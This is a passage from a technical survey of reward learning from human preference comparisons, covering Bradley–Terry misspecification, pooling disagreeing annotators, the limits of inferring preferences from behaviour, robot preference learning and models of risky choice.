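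Pukdee and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 16 items. They generated two sets of choices with the same closest Bradley–Terry model, but only one set followed the formula. The table shows the average error in the predicted probabilities, in percentage points.

| Comparisons | Choices follow Bradley–Terry | Choices do not |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.9 | 10.2 |
| 2,048 | 5.4 | 9.2 |
| 131,072 | 2.8 | 6.6 |

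Using about a thousand times as much data reduced the error by 60 percent in the first case and by 35 percent in the second. The learned scores approached their target about equally well in both cases. A developer who checked only whether the scores had stopped changing would see no sign of a problem.

### Margin and connectivity

With a realistic amount of data, the learner also makes estimation errors, and their size depends on which answers people compared. Pukdee and colleagues identify the margin, the gap between the true scores of two answers, as one quantity that matters. The learner still ranks two answers correctly if its error in estimating the margin is smaller than the margin itself, so pairs with large margins tolerate more error.

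Connectivity measures how well the collected pairs pin down the differences that will matter at test time. Suppose that people compared phones with phones and laptops with laptops, but never a phone with a laptop. The learner could add 10 to every laptop's score without changing its fit, so no amount of this data would show whether a given phone beats a given laptop. Connectivity here is zero. In general, it is the smallest value, over all pairs of reward functions the learner might choose, of the ratio

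average squared disagreement about score gaps on the collected pairs / variance of the difference between the two functions on test answers

The guarantee on accuracy, for any threshold k, is then

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − D × complexity / (k² × connectivity)

where D is a constant. The complexity term is larger for more flexible learners and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of comparisons n grows. A dataset with half the connectivity therefore needs about four times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. When the true reward function lies outside the learner's class, a similar bound also divides the squared error of the best available function, measured on the collected pairs, by the connectivity. A false assumption that does little harm on those pairs may do much more on others.

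In simulations, accuracy was consistently poor when connectivity was low, and sometimes poor even when it was high. Choosing pairs to raise connectivity helped only when margins were already large.

Pukdee and colleagues then trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets. Each model was a linear function of fixed features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four models on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following prompts.

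| Training dataset | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins but did better than the two datasets that emphasize safety, plausibly because its connectivity was much higher. Margins and connectivity do not fully explain the results, though. PKU-SafeRLHF had lower values of both than HH-RLHF but did slightly better, and UltraFeedback benefited from matching the test. The test labels also came from a Skywork reward model, whose Bradley–Terry scores cannot produce cycles, so this experiment could not detect the harm from wrongly assuming a utility function.

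### Pooling people who disagree

A single reward model for many people can be wrong even if each person's preferences are perfectly consistent. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study hidden context, which is anything that affects a choice but is missing from the learner's data, such as the identity of the person choosing. They prove that when there is hidden context, a Bradley–Terry learner ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a learner that can give each option any utility.

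The fitted utilities rank the options in the same order as the totals of their actual win rates. This is because, at the best fit, the win rates the model predicts for an option add up to the same total as its actual win rates, and an option with a higher utility always has a higher predicted total. A penalty on large utilities changes the predicted totals but not the order.

Suppose that 60 percent of people rank A over B over C, and 40 percent rank B over C over A.

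| Option | Win rate against the first rival | Win rate against the second rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 (B) | 0.6 (C) | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 (A) | 1.0 (C) | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 (A) | 0 (B) | 0.4 |

The fitted model ranks B first, although 60 percent of people prefer A to B and 60 percent prefer A to C. Its utilities are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C, so it predicts that A beats B 42 percent of the time rather than 60.

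B wins because of C, an option that nobody ranks first. If people had compared only A and B, A would have won. This violates a condition from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective one. The condition, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that the collective choice between two options should depend only on how people rank those two. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem about rules that accept any set of individual rankings, produce a complete and transitive collective ranking, and respect unanimous preferences. With three or more options, no such rule can also satisfy independence unless it follows one person.

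Every rule has some defect, so a low score on one condition does not by itself make the Borda count a bad rule. In the example, B is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 40 percent, so B is a reasonable compromise. A more practical worry is that people can manipulate the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 percent falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's total would drop to 0.8, C's would rise to 1.0, and A would win with 1.2.

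The rule also does not account for how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose the information is worth 10 units to each of the 20 percent of users who need it and −1 unit to each of the others, who find it annoying. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but 80 percent of comparisons go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

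A more flexible learner would not solve this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two imaginary populations in which everyone values option A at 0. In the first, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In the second, half value B at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. Both populations choose B half the time, so no method can use anonymous comparisons to distinguish them, even if it estimates every pair's choice probability perfectly. Ratings would distinguish them if everyone used the scale in the same way.

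Pooling does less harm when the hidden differences resemble noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda order matches the order of average utility if the hidden variation is independent across options and has the same distribution for each, subject to a mild technical condition. Momentary lapses of attention might fit that description, but political disagreement does not, because some answers divide people much more than others.

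As a remedy, they propose distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of utilities for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range indicates to the developer that people disagree about that answer or judged it by conflicting criteria. They tested the method on HH-RLHF, in which half the comparisons reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness, without labels showing the learner which was which. In one version of the method, the answers themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone. The share fell to 0.53 for the two combined, a sign that the method had detected missing information.

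A distributional reward model also gave some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 25.1 percent of jailbreak prompts. A distributional model made this error for 13.4 percent when it scored each reply by the 1st percentile of its utility range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 percent, compared with 68.2 percent for the ordinary model. The protection depended on using the low percentile, because the same distributional model made the error for 32.1 percent of prompts when it scored replies by their average utility.

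### Linear rewards and unanimous preferences

With a free utility for each option, the Borda count at least respects unanimity. If everyone prefers A to B, A wins at least as often as B against every other option and also beats B directly, so A's total is higher. A learner restricted to linear rewards to reduce the number of comparisons needed can lose even this property.

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) test linear rewards against two conditions from social choice theory. Pareto optimality requires the learner to rank A above B if every person does. Pairwise majority consistency requires the learner to choose the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if some linear reward produces that ranking. They prove that a linear learner fails both conditions if it minimizes any of a broad family of convex losses, which includes the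 Bradley–Terry loss. A learner fails a condition if it gives a ranking that violates it for at least one set of options and people.

An example adapted from their proof shows how this happens. Six answers have two features each.

| Answer | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| A′ | 1.99 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| B′ | 0.99 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | −0.01 | 0.005 |

Sixty percent of people rank the answers in the order A, A′, B, B′, C′, C, as they would if they put a weight of 1 on the first feature and 4 on the second. The other 40 percent rank them in the order C′, C, B′, B, A′, A, as they would with a weight of −1 on the first feature and 0 on the second. Everyone prefers C′ to C, and the learner sees every person's complete ranking.

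The Bradley–Terry fit gives the first feature a weight of about 0.27 and the second a weight of about 0.01. C′ then scores about 0.003 below C, although everyone prefers C′. The disagreement over the three widely separated groups of answers almost entirely determines the two weights. Ranking C and C′ wrongly barely increases the loss, because their features are so similar that any moderate weights predict close to 50 percent for that pair. The fit also fails the majority condition, because linear weights could produce the ranking held by 60 percent of people, but the fit produces a different one.

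The linear restriction causes the Pareto failure. Ge and colleagues cite Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, who found that Bradley–Terry satisfies Pareto optimality when the reward function is unrestricted. Majority consistency can fail even then, as the Borda example shows.

Ge and colleagues propose a different rule that satisfies both conditions. It counts how many rivals each answer beats by majority vote. Then, working from the top of the ranking down, it picks the answer with the highest count among the remaining answers that some linear reward could place there without overriding a unanimous preference. A computer can do this efficiently. The rule requires the majority's choice on every pair and the set of unanimous preferences, and they suggest estimating both by sampling when few comparisons are available.

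These results are theoretical and were not meant to outperform existing methods. The theorem does not show how often real datasets produce such failures. It also treats the features as fixed, whereas training a whole network changes the features along with the weights. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports that, on synthetic and real preference data, a practical algorithm for linear rewards produced fewer violations of both conditions than a linear Bradley–Terry model.

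### Choices without a theory of error

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learner has to assume something about how people turn their preferences into choices, even at the risk of assuming something false, because otherwise it could never work out what people want, however much it observed.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the behaviour, which any reward function can explain when combined with a suitable planner. Someone who chooses A over B 80 percent of the time may want A and make a mistake one time in five, or may want B and make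 a mistake four times in five. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the second explanation reverses both the sign of the utility gap and the gap's effect on choice, so the probability of choosing A is still 80 percent.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker game. Alice has a strong hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two explanations give her exactly opposite reward functions.

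Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given explanation. They show that three absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour regardless.
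- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward.

Any explanation of the behaviour can generate it, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program that generates the behaviour. A few extra instructions turn that program into any of the three absurd explanations, so all three are close to the shortest possible. A few extra instructions can also reverse both the reward function and the planner in any explanation, so the correct account of a person is about as simple as one in which they have the opposite desires. These results hold for any programming language that can express the extra instructions briefly.

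Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct explanation is considerably longer than the absurd ones, partly because it would have to specify the size of every bias. In experiments on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about what is rational, so an explanation that labels some choices as mistakes contains information that is not in the behaviour. And nobody has yet found a simple method of extracting preferences from behaviour, despite a long history of attempts.

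These reasons are weaker than the proofs. Human behaviour is very complex, so a correct explanation could be long and still be the shortest one available. If the brain contains something like goals and a procedure for pursuing them, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might well include both. Extra information also does not always require a longer program, since a short set of physical laws contains information about events that never happened. Finally, the argument seems to prove too much, because an argument of the same form would suggest that simplicity cannot identify the real laws of physics, given that a single law listing every event could also "explain" the history of the universe.

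The comparison with physics is limited, however, because researchers have good reason to think that the same laws apply under many different starting conditions, but less reason to think that a brain divides neatly into wants and methods. The replies also leave the problem of opposite desires unsolved. Even if the correct explanation is the shortest, its reverse is only slightly longer. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of length, so a difference of ten bits would favour the correct one by about a thousand to one. But the size of the difference depends on the programming language, and some languages would favour the reverse. More observations could not correct this, because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

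This matters a great deal for a system that acts on the reward function it has inferred, but not for a learner that only has to predict choices. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever such a system does, some reward function consistent with all its observations would give it at least half the largest possible loss.

The weak assumption that people choose the option they prefer more often than not removes the worst ambiguity in pairwise comparisons, because it lets a learner rule out the possibility that people want the opposite of what they choose. Bradley–Terry and the other random utility models all make this assumption, but it fails when people make the same mistake consistently. If annotators choose longer answers because they skim them and mistake length for quality, the learner will conclude that they want long answers. To conclude anything else, it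 needs assumptions about which choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observations of behaviour alone cannot establish them. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that people already share many of these assumptions. They also describe a promising method, which starts with a model of a planner that makes random errors and adapts it to fit a person's systematic errors. The method can infer these errors from data only because it starts with a reasonable guess, which serves as a soft prior on how people err.

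## Simulations and robot tasks with a known reward

In simulations, researchers write the reward function that generates the choices, so they can measure the error in the learned reward directly. The simulated people usually choose by the formula that the learner assumes. Most simulations therefore show how quickly a learner finds the reward when that formula is correct, but not whether real people follow it. Researchers can also make the simulated people violate the formula and measure how much worse the learner does.

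Much of this work concerns robots. The person compares two short clips, called segments, taken from trajectories, which are records of the states a robot passed through and the actions it took. The learner usually gives each step a reward, adds up the rewards in each segment, and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the two totals. If each segment has 50 steps, a single answer shows only that one sum of 50 rewards is probably larger than another.

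Two reward functions with different values can lead a robot to behave the same way. Researchers therefore often judge a learned reward by how well it predicts new choices or how well a robot trained on it performs, even when they could compare it directly with the true reward.

### Linear and smooth rewards

In 2020, most methods that chose their own questions assumed that reward was linear in a few hand-picked features. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) replaced the linear function with a Gaussian process, which assumes only that similar trajectories have similar rewards.

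A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Before the learner sees any choices, it treats the rewards of all trajectories as normally distributed and correlated, with a higher correlation between trajectories that are more alike. A formula called the kernel sets the correlation. Bıyık and colleagues use a version of

k(x, x′) = exp(−c × (distance between x and x′)²)

where x and x′ are the feature lists of two trajectories, and c sets how quickly the correlation falls with distance. Suppose that c is 1, and the learner has established that one trajectory has a reward of 1. Its best guess for a trajectory 0.5 units away is then exp(−0.25), or 0.78. For a trajectory 2 units away, the best guess is exp(−4), or 0.02, which is almost the same as the starting guess of zero. One answer therefore informs the learner about the neighbourhood of the two trajectories, but about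 little else.

This prior is soft, so with enough comparisons the process can fit almost any pattern of rewards, but with few it favours smooth functions over jagged ones. Someone still has to choose a small number of features, because the calculations become heavy when there are many.

Bıyık and colleagues also had the learner pick the question with the highest expected information gain. The best question is one whose answer the learner cannot predict but the person can give with confidence. If half of the plausible reward functions strongly favour trajectory A and the other half trajectory B, the answer provides nearly one bit of information. If the two trajectories are identical, the answer is also unpredictable, but it provides no information because every reward function gives each option a 50 percent chance of being chosen.

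They tested the method in two simulations. One had a car described by four features, such as its speed and its distance from another car, and the other had a robot that hit a falling capsule towards baskets. The simulated person's true reward was either linear or quadratic, with random coefficients, and the linear learner and the Gaussian process each asked up to 200 questions. When the true reward was linear, the linear learner improved faster, but the Gaussian process eventually matched it. When the true reward was quadratic, the Gaussian process did better, and the linear learner's results varied widely, depending on how well a linear function could approximate the true reward. Each result comes from only five random reward functions.

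Ten people then taught a real robot a version of mini-golf. Each person privately gave eight targets distinct scores from 2 to 9. The robot was not given the targets' locations and tried to learn the reward as a function of the speed and angle of its shot. Each method received 15 answers per person. Afterwards the robot played the shot with the highest learned reward under each method, and the person scored it from 1 to 9.

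| Reward model | Choice of questions | Accuracy on new pairs | Rating of best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Most informative | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear | Most informative | 62% | 3.4 |

Each person was tested on five pairs, so the gap between 74 and 62 percent is six answers out of 50. The task also put the linear model at a large disadvantage. A linear function of speed and angle always peaks at an extreme, so the linear learner could never recommend a target in the middle. The two lower rows show that learners with equal accuracy can recommend very different shots. When the questions were random, the Gaussian process predicted choices no better than the linear model, but people liked its best shot more.

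The measured benefit of choosing questions also depends on the test set. Bıyık and colleagues selected a varied set of test trajectories because random robot movements are mostly uninteresting. They note that when tested on mostly uninteresting trajectories, random questions can appear to work as well as chosen ones, or better.

### Asking which features matter

A comparison shows which option a person prefers, but not why. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) also asked why. Their main example uses mushrooms with six features, such as colour, smell and weight, each with three possible values. The person chooses between two mushrooms, says which one is better on each feature, and describes which features influenced the choice.

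The learner treats any feature the person does not mention as irrelevant to that choice, so it can swap the two mushrooms' values on that feature and assume the person's choice would stay the same. If the person mentions only colour and the mushrooms differ in all five other features, one answer yields 31 additional comparisons without further questions. The person, rather than the researcher, supplies this sparsity assumption, and it can differ from one choice to the next.

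With simulated people, the combined method needed fewer pairs than ordinary comparisons to learn an accurate reward. Its advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered, and smaller when all six did. Each part of the method also helped by itself. But Peng and colleagues count pairs of mushrooms, and each pair in the combined method comes with six more answers and a description. The reduction in human effort is therefore smaller than the reduction in pairs. The true reward was also a weighted sum of the features, which is the form built into the learner. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some preferences do not break down this way. For example, a person may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about size, colour or bounciness in themselves.

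In a test with flight bookings, the language model GPT-4 extracted the relevant features from descriptions written by real people. The combined method again learned faster than plain comparisons. In another study, 36 people answered questions about mushrooms, 12 for each type of question. The results resembled the simulations, and people who gave descriptions did not take significantly longer than people who only compared mushrooms. This is weak evidence of equal effort, because the groups were small and people who answered the feature questions without giving a description took longer.

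Peng and colleagues also gave the participants a reward function and trained them to calculate each mushroom's score, so the answers did not express the participants' own tastes. The study shows that people can communicate a known sparse rule through such answers, but it provides no evidence that their own preferences are sparse.

### Working out which steps matter

In a robot task, the learner has to divide the credit for a choice among the steps in the two segments. *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2022) does this with a method called PRIOR, which adds two penalties to the usual Bradley–Terry objective as soft constraints. Each penalty uses its own auxiliary model. The first model predicts the last state in a trajectory from the earlier ones, and its penalty pushes the learner to divide reward among states in proportion to their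 influence on that prediction. The second predicts the person's choice from both segments together, and its penalty pushes reward towards the states that affect that prediction most.

Verma and Metcalf say that PRIOR halves the feedback needed. The figure comes from an eight-by-eight grid in which an agent must walk from one corner to the opposite one. A simulated teacher who never made mistakes preferred whichever segment stayed closer to the goal on average. PRIOR learned a suitable reward from 40 comparisons, whereas PEBBLE, an established method without the penalties, needed 96.

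The result depends heavily on the sign of the reward. In this task every step should have a negative reward, so that the agent reaches the goal quickly. After 40 comparisons, PEBBLE gave higher rewards to squares nearer the goal, but all its rewards were positive, which encourages the agent to keep walking. When Verma and Metcalf forced all rewards to lie between −1 and 0, the difference in behaviour disappeared, and both methods produced an agent that took the best route. PRIOR's reward was still closer to the true one, at a distance of 0.54 compared with 0.82 for PEBBLE.

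It is also unclear why PRIOR found the right sign. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step does not change the difference between the totals of two eight-step segments. It does not change either penalty, because both depend only on how rewards compare with one another. Apart from a limit of −1 to 1 on each reward, nothing in the objective favours negative rewards, so the success may come from details of the training.

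*Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) develops the idea further, keeping the assumption that important states are those that help predict the rest of a trajectory. It reports that the method needs less feedback and is less affected by incorrect answers.

### Neural rewards in a small subspace

Gaussian processes and linear models suit tasks with a few good features. For other tasks, researchers mostly use neural networks, whose thousands of weights make it hard to work out how uncertain the learner should be after a few answers. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) addresses this with PreferenceEKF, which restricts how the weights can change.

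The network has two hidden layers of 64 units, and so more than 4,200 weights. PreferenceEKF first trains it briefly on eight comparisons and saves 200 snapshots of the weights along the way. It then finds the main directions in which the weights moved. From that point on, the weights can change only along these 200 directions:

weights = starting weights + A × z

where A is a fixed table of directions and z is a list of 200 numbers. The learner starts with a normal distribution over z, centred on zero. The method therefore combines a hard restriction, because it excludes every network outside the subspace, with a soft prior on the networks inside it.

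After each new answer, an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements, updates the distribution. It changes z in proportion to the difference between the answer, coded as 0 or 1, and the probability the network predicted. If the network gave option A a 90 percent chance, a choice of B changes z nine times as much as a choice of A. The filter needs to process each answer only once.

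Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks, including running robots, a hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. Each learner received 60 comparisons after the first eight. The simulated person followed the Bradley–Terry formula and picked the segment with the lower total about 5 to 15 percent of the time. The measure was log-likelihood, which is log loss with the sign reversed, so higher is better. Over the course of learning, PreferenceEKF did significantly better than three common ways of estimating a network's uncertainty:

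- an ensemble, which trains several networks and checks where they disagree
- dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network
- the Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the best weights.

PreferenceEKF did about as well as a fourth method, which estimates uncertainty only in the network's last layer (p = 0.064 for the difference), but took 12 minutes instead of 13 hours.

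It is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from the restriction. In a separate test of computing time, PreferenceEKF scored −0.22 and an ensemble of five networks scored −0.52. Always predicting 50 percent would score −0.69. With 100 networks, the ensemble reached −0.31, against −0.26 for PreferenceEKF with 100 samples. This suggests that much of the ensemble's disadvantage came from having few members, although the scores come from only three runs and the ensemble did worse with 150 networks than with 100. Still, PreferenceEKF also led in a comparison across all 12 tasks in which every method used five members.

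The choice of directions also seems to matter less than one might expect. In a test on one task, random directions worked at least as well as the learned ones once there were enough of them. In another test, Zhou and Biyik used random directions without the eight initial comparisons, and the method still outperformed the others. These results suggest that the benefit comes from estimating few numbers and tracking their uncertainty well, rather than from knowledge of the task.

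Other results limit the conclusions that can be drawn from the main test. PreferenceEKF did no better with questions chosen for their information gain than with random ones (p = 0.077), so its efficiency came mainly from how it used the answers. When Zhou and Biyik trained robots on the learned rewards, the robots performed similarly under all five methods. The robots learned from recorded behaviour, and if those recordings already show expert performance, a robot can do well by copying them, whatever the quality of the learned reward. On tasks with camera images, PreferenceEKF only matched the ensemble.

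Zhou and Biyik also replaced the simulated choices with labels from people recruited online. None of the methods predicted these labels well, and none benefited from choosing which questions to ask. They suggest that the annotators disagreed with one another, which a method designed for one person's preferences cannot represent. Another possible reason is that people do not judge a segment by adding up its rewards.

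### Summed reward and regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, question the summed-reward assumption, which they call the partial return model. They propose that people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far the decisions in it fall short of the best possible ones. Let V(s) be the highest total reward that anyone could still collect from state s. If actions have predictable results,

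regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the segment + V(end))

and the chance of choosing segment 1 over segment 2 is the logistic function of regret₂ − regret₁.

Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away, so V(start) is −5. In one segment, it takes two steps towards the goal and ends three steps away. Its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In another segment, it takes two steps in the wrong direction and ends seven steps away, which gives a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both segments have a summed reward of −2, so the partial return model predicts that people choose each segment half the time. The regret model predicts that they choose the first segment 98 percent of the time.

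Knox and colleagues prove that when choices between segments are based on regret, an unlimited number of comparisons is enough to find a reward function with the same optimal behaviour as the true one. A segment has zero regret only if every action in it is optimal, so the top-ranked segments reveal all the optimal actions.

Choices based on summed reward do not always contain this information. If each step has a reward of −1, adding 2 to every reward makes it +1. The difference in summed reward between two segments of equal length stays the same, and so do the choice probabilities. But the robot should now avoid the goal for as long as possible. This is the same ambiguity as in the PRIOR experiment, and no amount of data removes it.

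Learning from comparisons of outcomes can also fail when the person never makes mistakes. For example, a gamble might win a prize or lose 10 points with equal probability, while a safe option is worth nothing. Someone who judges by outcome ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, whether the prize is 11 points or 9. But the gamble is worth taking only when the prize is 11, which makes its average value 0.5 rather than −0.5. Occasional mistakes would help the learner, because their frequency shows how far apart the outcomes are in value. Someone who judges by regret can reveal the better choice without making mistakes, because with a prize of 11 they prefer the decision to gamble even after seeing it lose.

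Knox and colleagues tested which model fits real people by training online workers on a delivery game with known rewards, such as 50 points for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and then having them compare segments. The regret model predicted the workers' choices better, and the rewards learned with it tended to lead to better deliveries, whether the choices were human or simulated. In games that end at a goal, the partial return model did extremely badly unless the researchers added a workaround for the constant.

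The regret model also makes a strong assumption, that people recognise good decisions when they see them. This is reasonable for trained players of a simple game, but less so for a novice watching a complicated machine. Regret and summed reward give the same probabilities when actions have predictable results and both segments begin in the same state and run to the end of the task. Two complete answers to one prompt would meet these conditions, provided the conversation ends there.

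*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that a learner that treats choices based on regret as if they came from summed reward will score each step as the negative of its regret. In the example above, a step towards the goal would score 0 and a step away −2. A robot that maximised these scores exactly would still take the best route. But the scores depend on where the goal is, so if the goal moved, the robot would keep walking to the old location, whereas the true reward of −1 per step would still lead it to the new one. Small errors in the scores could also make a loop of steps total slightly above zero, and the robot could then gain by circling forever.

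The summed-reward assumption remains common. All five methods that Zhou and Biyik compared in 2026 rely on it.

### Simulated people with biases

Other studies test what happens when the learner has a wrong theory of how people choose and learns from demonstrations. In these studies, the learner watches a person act instead of asking for comparisons. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases in random decision problems and a driving task. When the learner knew the bias, the irrational behaviour sometimes made the reward harder to infer and sometimes easier. When the learner wrongly assumed that the person chose well apart from random error, as in the Bradley–Terry model, its inferences worsened by much more than they varied from one bias to another.

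One simulated person looked only a few steps ahead, and so walked to a small nearby reward because a larger one was too far away to notice. A learner that assumed the person's mistakes were random concluded that the nearby reward could not be much smaller than the distant one.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how accurate a theory of human behaviour has to be for reward inference in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They prove that a small bias in the theory, if designed to do as much harm as possible, can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. They also identify conditions under which the reward error is at most proportional to the error in the theory, and they support the analysis with simulated and human data.

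The Bradley–Terry formula shows how both can be true. A choice probability of 99 percent implies a utility gap of 4.6, and 99.9 percent implies 6.9, so an error of less than one percentage point in the theory of choice shifts the gap by 2.3. The shift has no upper limit as the probabilities approach certainty. But if all the probabilities lie between 10 and 90 percent, a one-point error shifts the gap by at most about 0.11. Comparisons between options of similar value are therefore safer when the theory is slightly wrong.

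An alternative is to learn the biases from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tried this with demonstrations, by training a neural network to imitate how a person plans. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that behaviour alone cannot separate how a person plans from what they want, so any such method needs a further assumption. Learning the planner sometimes led to a better reward than assuming the wrong bias. But to make the planner learnable, the researchers had to replace exact planning with an approximation, which lost far more accuracy than learning the bias gained. They recommend combining flexible learning with what psychologists already know about human biases. A learner that assumes regret faces a similar difficulty, because it has to work out the best possible behaviour under every reward function it considers. Knox and colleagues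 also resorted to an approximation in their experiments.

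## Experiments on choices between gambles

Gambles let researchers study real people with almost as much control as a simulation provides. A gamble is a list of payoffs and their probabilities, such as an equal chance of winning or losing $100. Two such lists describe a choice completely, so no features are hidden from the learner, and rival theories make exact predictions about it. Researchers can also pay people according to the gambles they pick, to encourage careful answers.

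For each pair of gambles, called a problem, the data usually record what share of people's choices went to each gamble. The learner predicts this share, and researchers score the predictions by mean squared error (MSE), the average squared gap between the predicted and observed shares. They often multiply the MSE by 100, so 1.00 means a typical error of about 10 percentage points, and 4.00 means about 20.

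### Three theories of risky choice

Expected utility theory assumes that a person gives each payoff x a utility u(x), weights it by its probability p, and adds up the results:

V = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

Suppose that a person's utility is the square root of the amount of money they receive. A 50 percent chance of $100 then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, while $40 for sure has a utility of about 6.3. The person takes the $40, although the gamble pays $50 on average.

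Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, replaces u in this formula with a value function that can treat losses differently from gains, and replaces each probability p with a decision weight π(p). If a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain, a bet with even chances of winning or losing $100 has a negative value, which fits the finding that most people turn it down.

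BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), which Ido Erev and colleagues published in 2017, simulates 4,000 people who imagine how the gambles might turn out. Each simulated person chooses gamble A over gamble B if this sum is above zero:

A's advantage in expected value + A's average advantage in the imagined outcomes + random noise

The imagined outcomes come from four "sampling tools", which reproduce people's common tendencies to expect the worst outcome, treat all outcomes as equally likely, care more about whether a payoff is a gain or a loss than about its size, and avoid the gamble they are more likely to regret. In a choice between $3 for sure and a 10 percent chance of $32, the gamble is worth $3.20 on average, but only treating the outcomes as equally likely favours it. The other three tendencies favour the sure $3, because it has the better worst case, is certain to be a gain,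 and pays more nine times in ten.

Expected utility and prospect theory give each gamble a value that does not depend on the alternative, so they are utility models. BEAST is not a utility model, because it includes regret, which depends on the payoffs of both gambles. A learner can therefore have a lot of built-in structure without assuming a utility function.

### The choice prediction competitions

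In 2015 and 2018, researchers held competitions to predict people's choices between gambles. People recruited at two Israeli universities made 25 choices in each problem, in five blocks of five. From the second block on, they saw what both gambles had paid. Some problems hid the probabilities of one gamble. The problems included demonstrations of 14 known anomalies, such as the Allais paradox, in which common choices contradict expected utility theory. For the 2018 competition, the organisers published people's choices in 210 problems and held back another 60 problems until after the deadline.

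Only one of the 20 entries in 2018 used no behavioural theory, and it came 16th, as Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019) report in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*. The winner was a machine-learning model that combined many small decision trees, and its inputs included BEAST's predictions and features based on BEAST's components. The runner-up relied heavily on BEAST and used no machine learning, and its predictions were not significantly worse than the winner's.

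Plonsky and colleagues also express accuracy as an equivalent number of people observed. The winner's predictions were about as accurate as using the average choice of 24 people to predict the next person's choice on the same problem. The equivalent number was about 23 for the runner-up and about 15 for the theory-free entry.

The theory a learner used also mattered. The same researchers compared several theories on problems that stated all the probabilities and gave no feedback. BEAST had an MSE × 100 of 1.00. Cumulative prospect theory, the most popular modern version of prospect theory, had 1.98 when it allowed for randomness in choice. A version without randomness, which predicts that everyone picks the gamble with the higher value, had 14.06.

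They then gave each theory's predictions, along with a description of the problem, to a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. This reduced the error of the version of prospect theory without randomness to 2.32. The version with randomness improved only to 1.90, still about twice BEAST's error. With 182 training problems, the forest could largely correct for a poor account of randomness, but not for the other differences between prospect theory and BEAST. BEAST had an advantage in this comparison because its developers had designed it to reproduce the anomalies in the competition problems. Three of these developers also worked on the comparison.

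### Pretraining a network on BEAST

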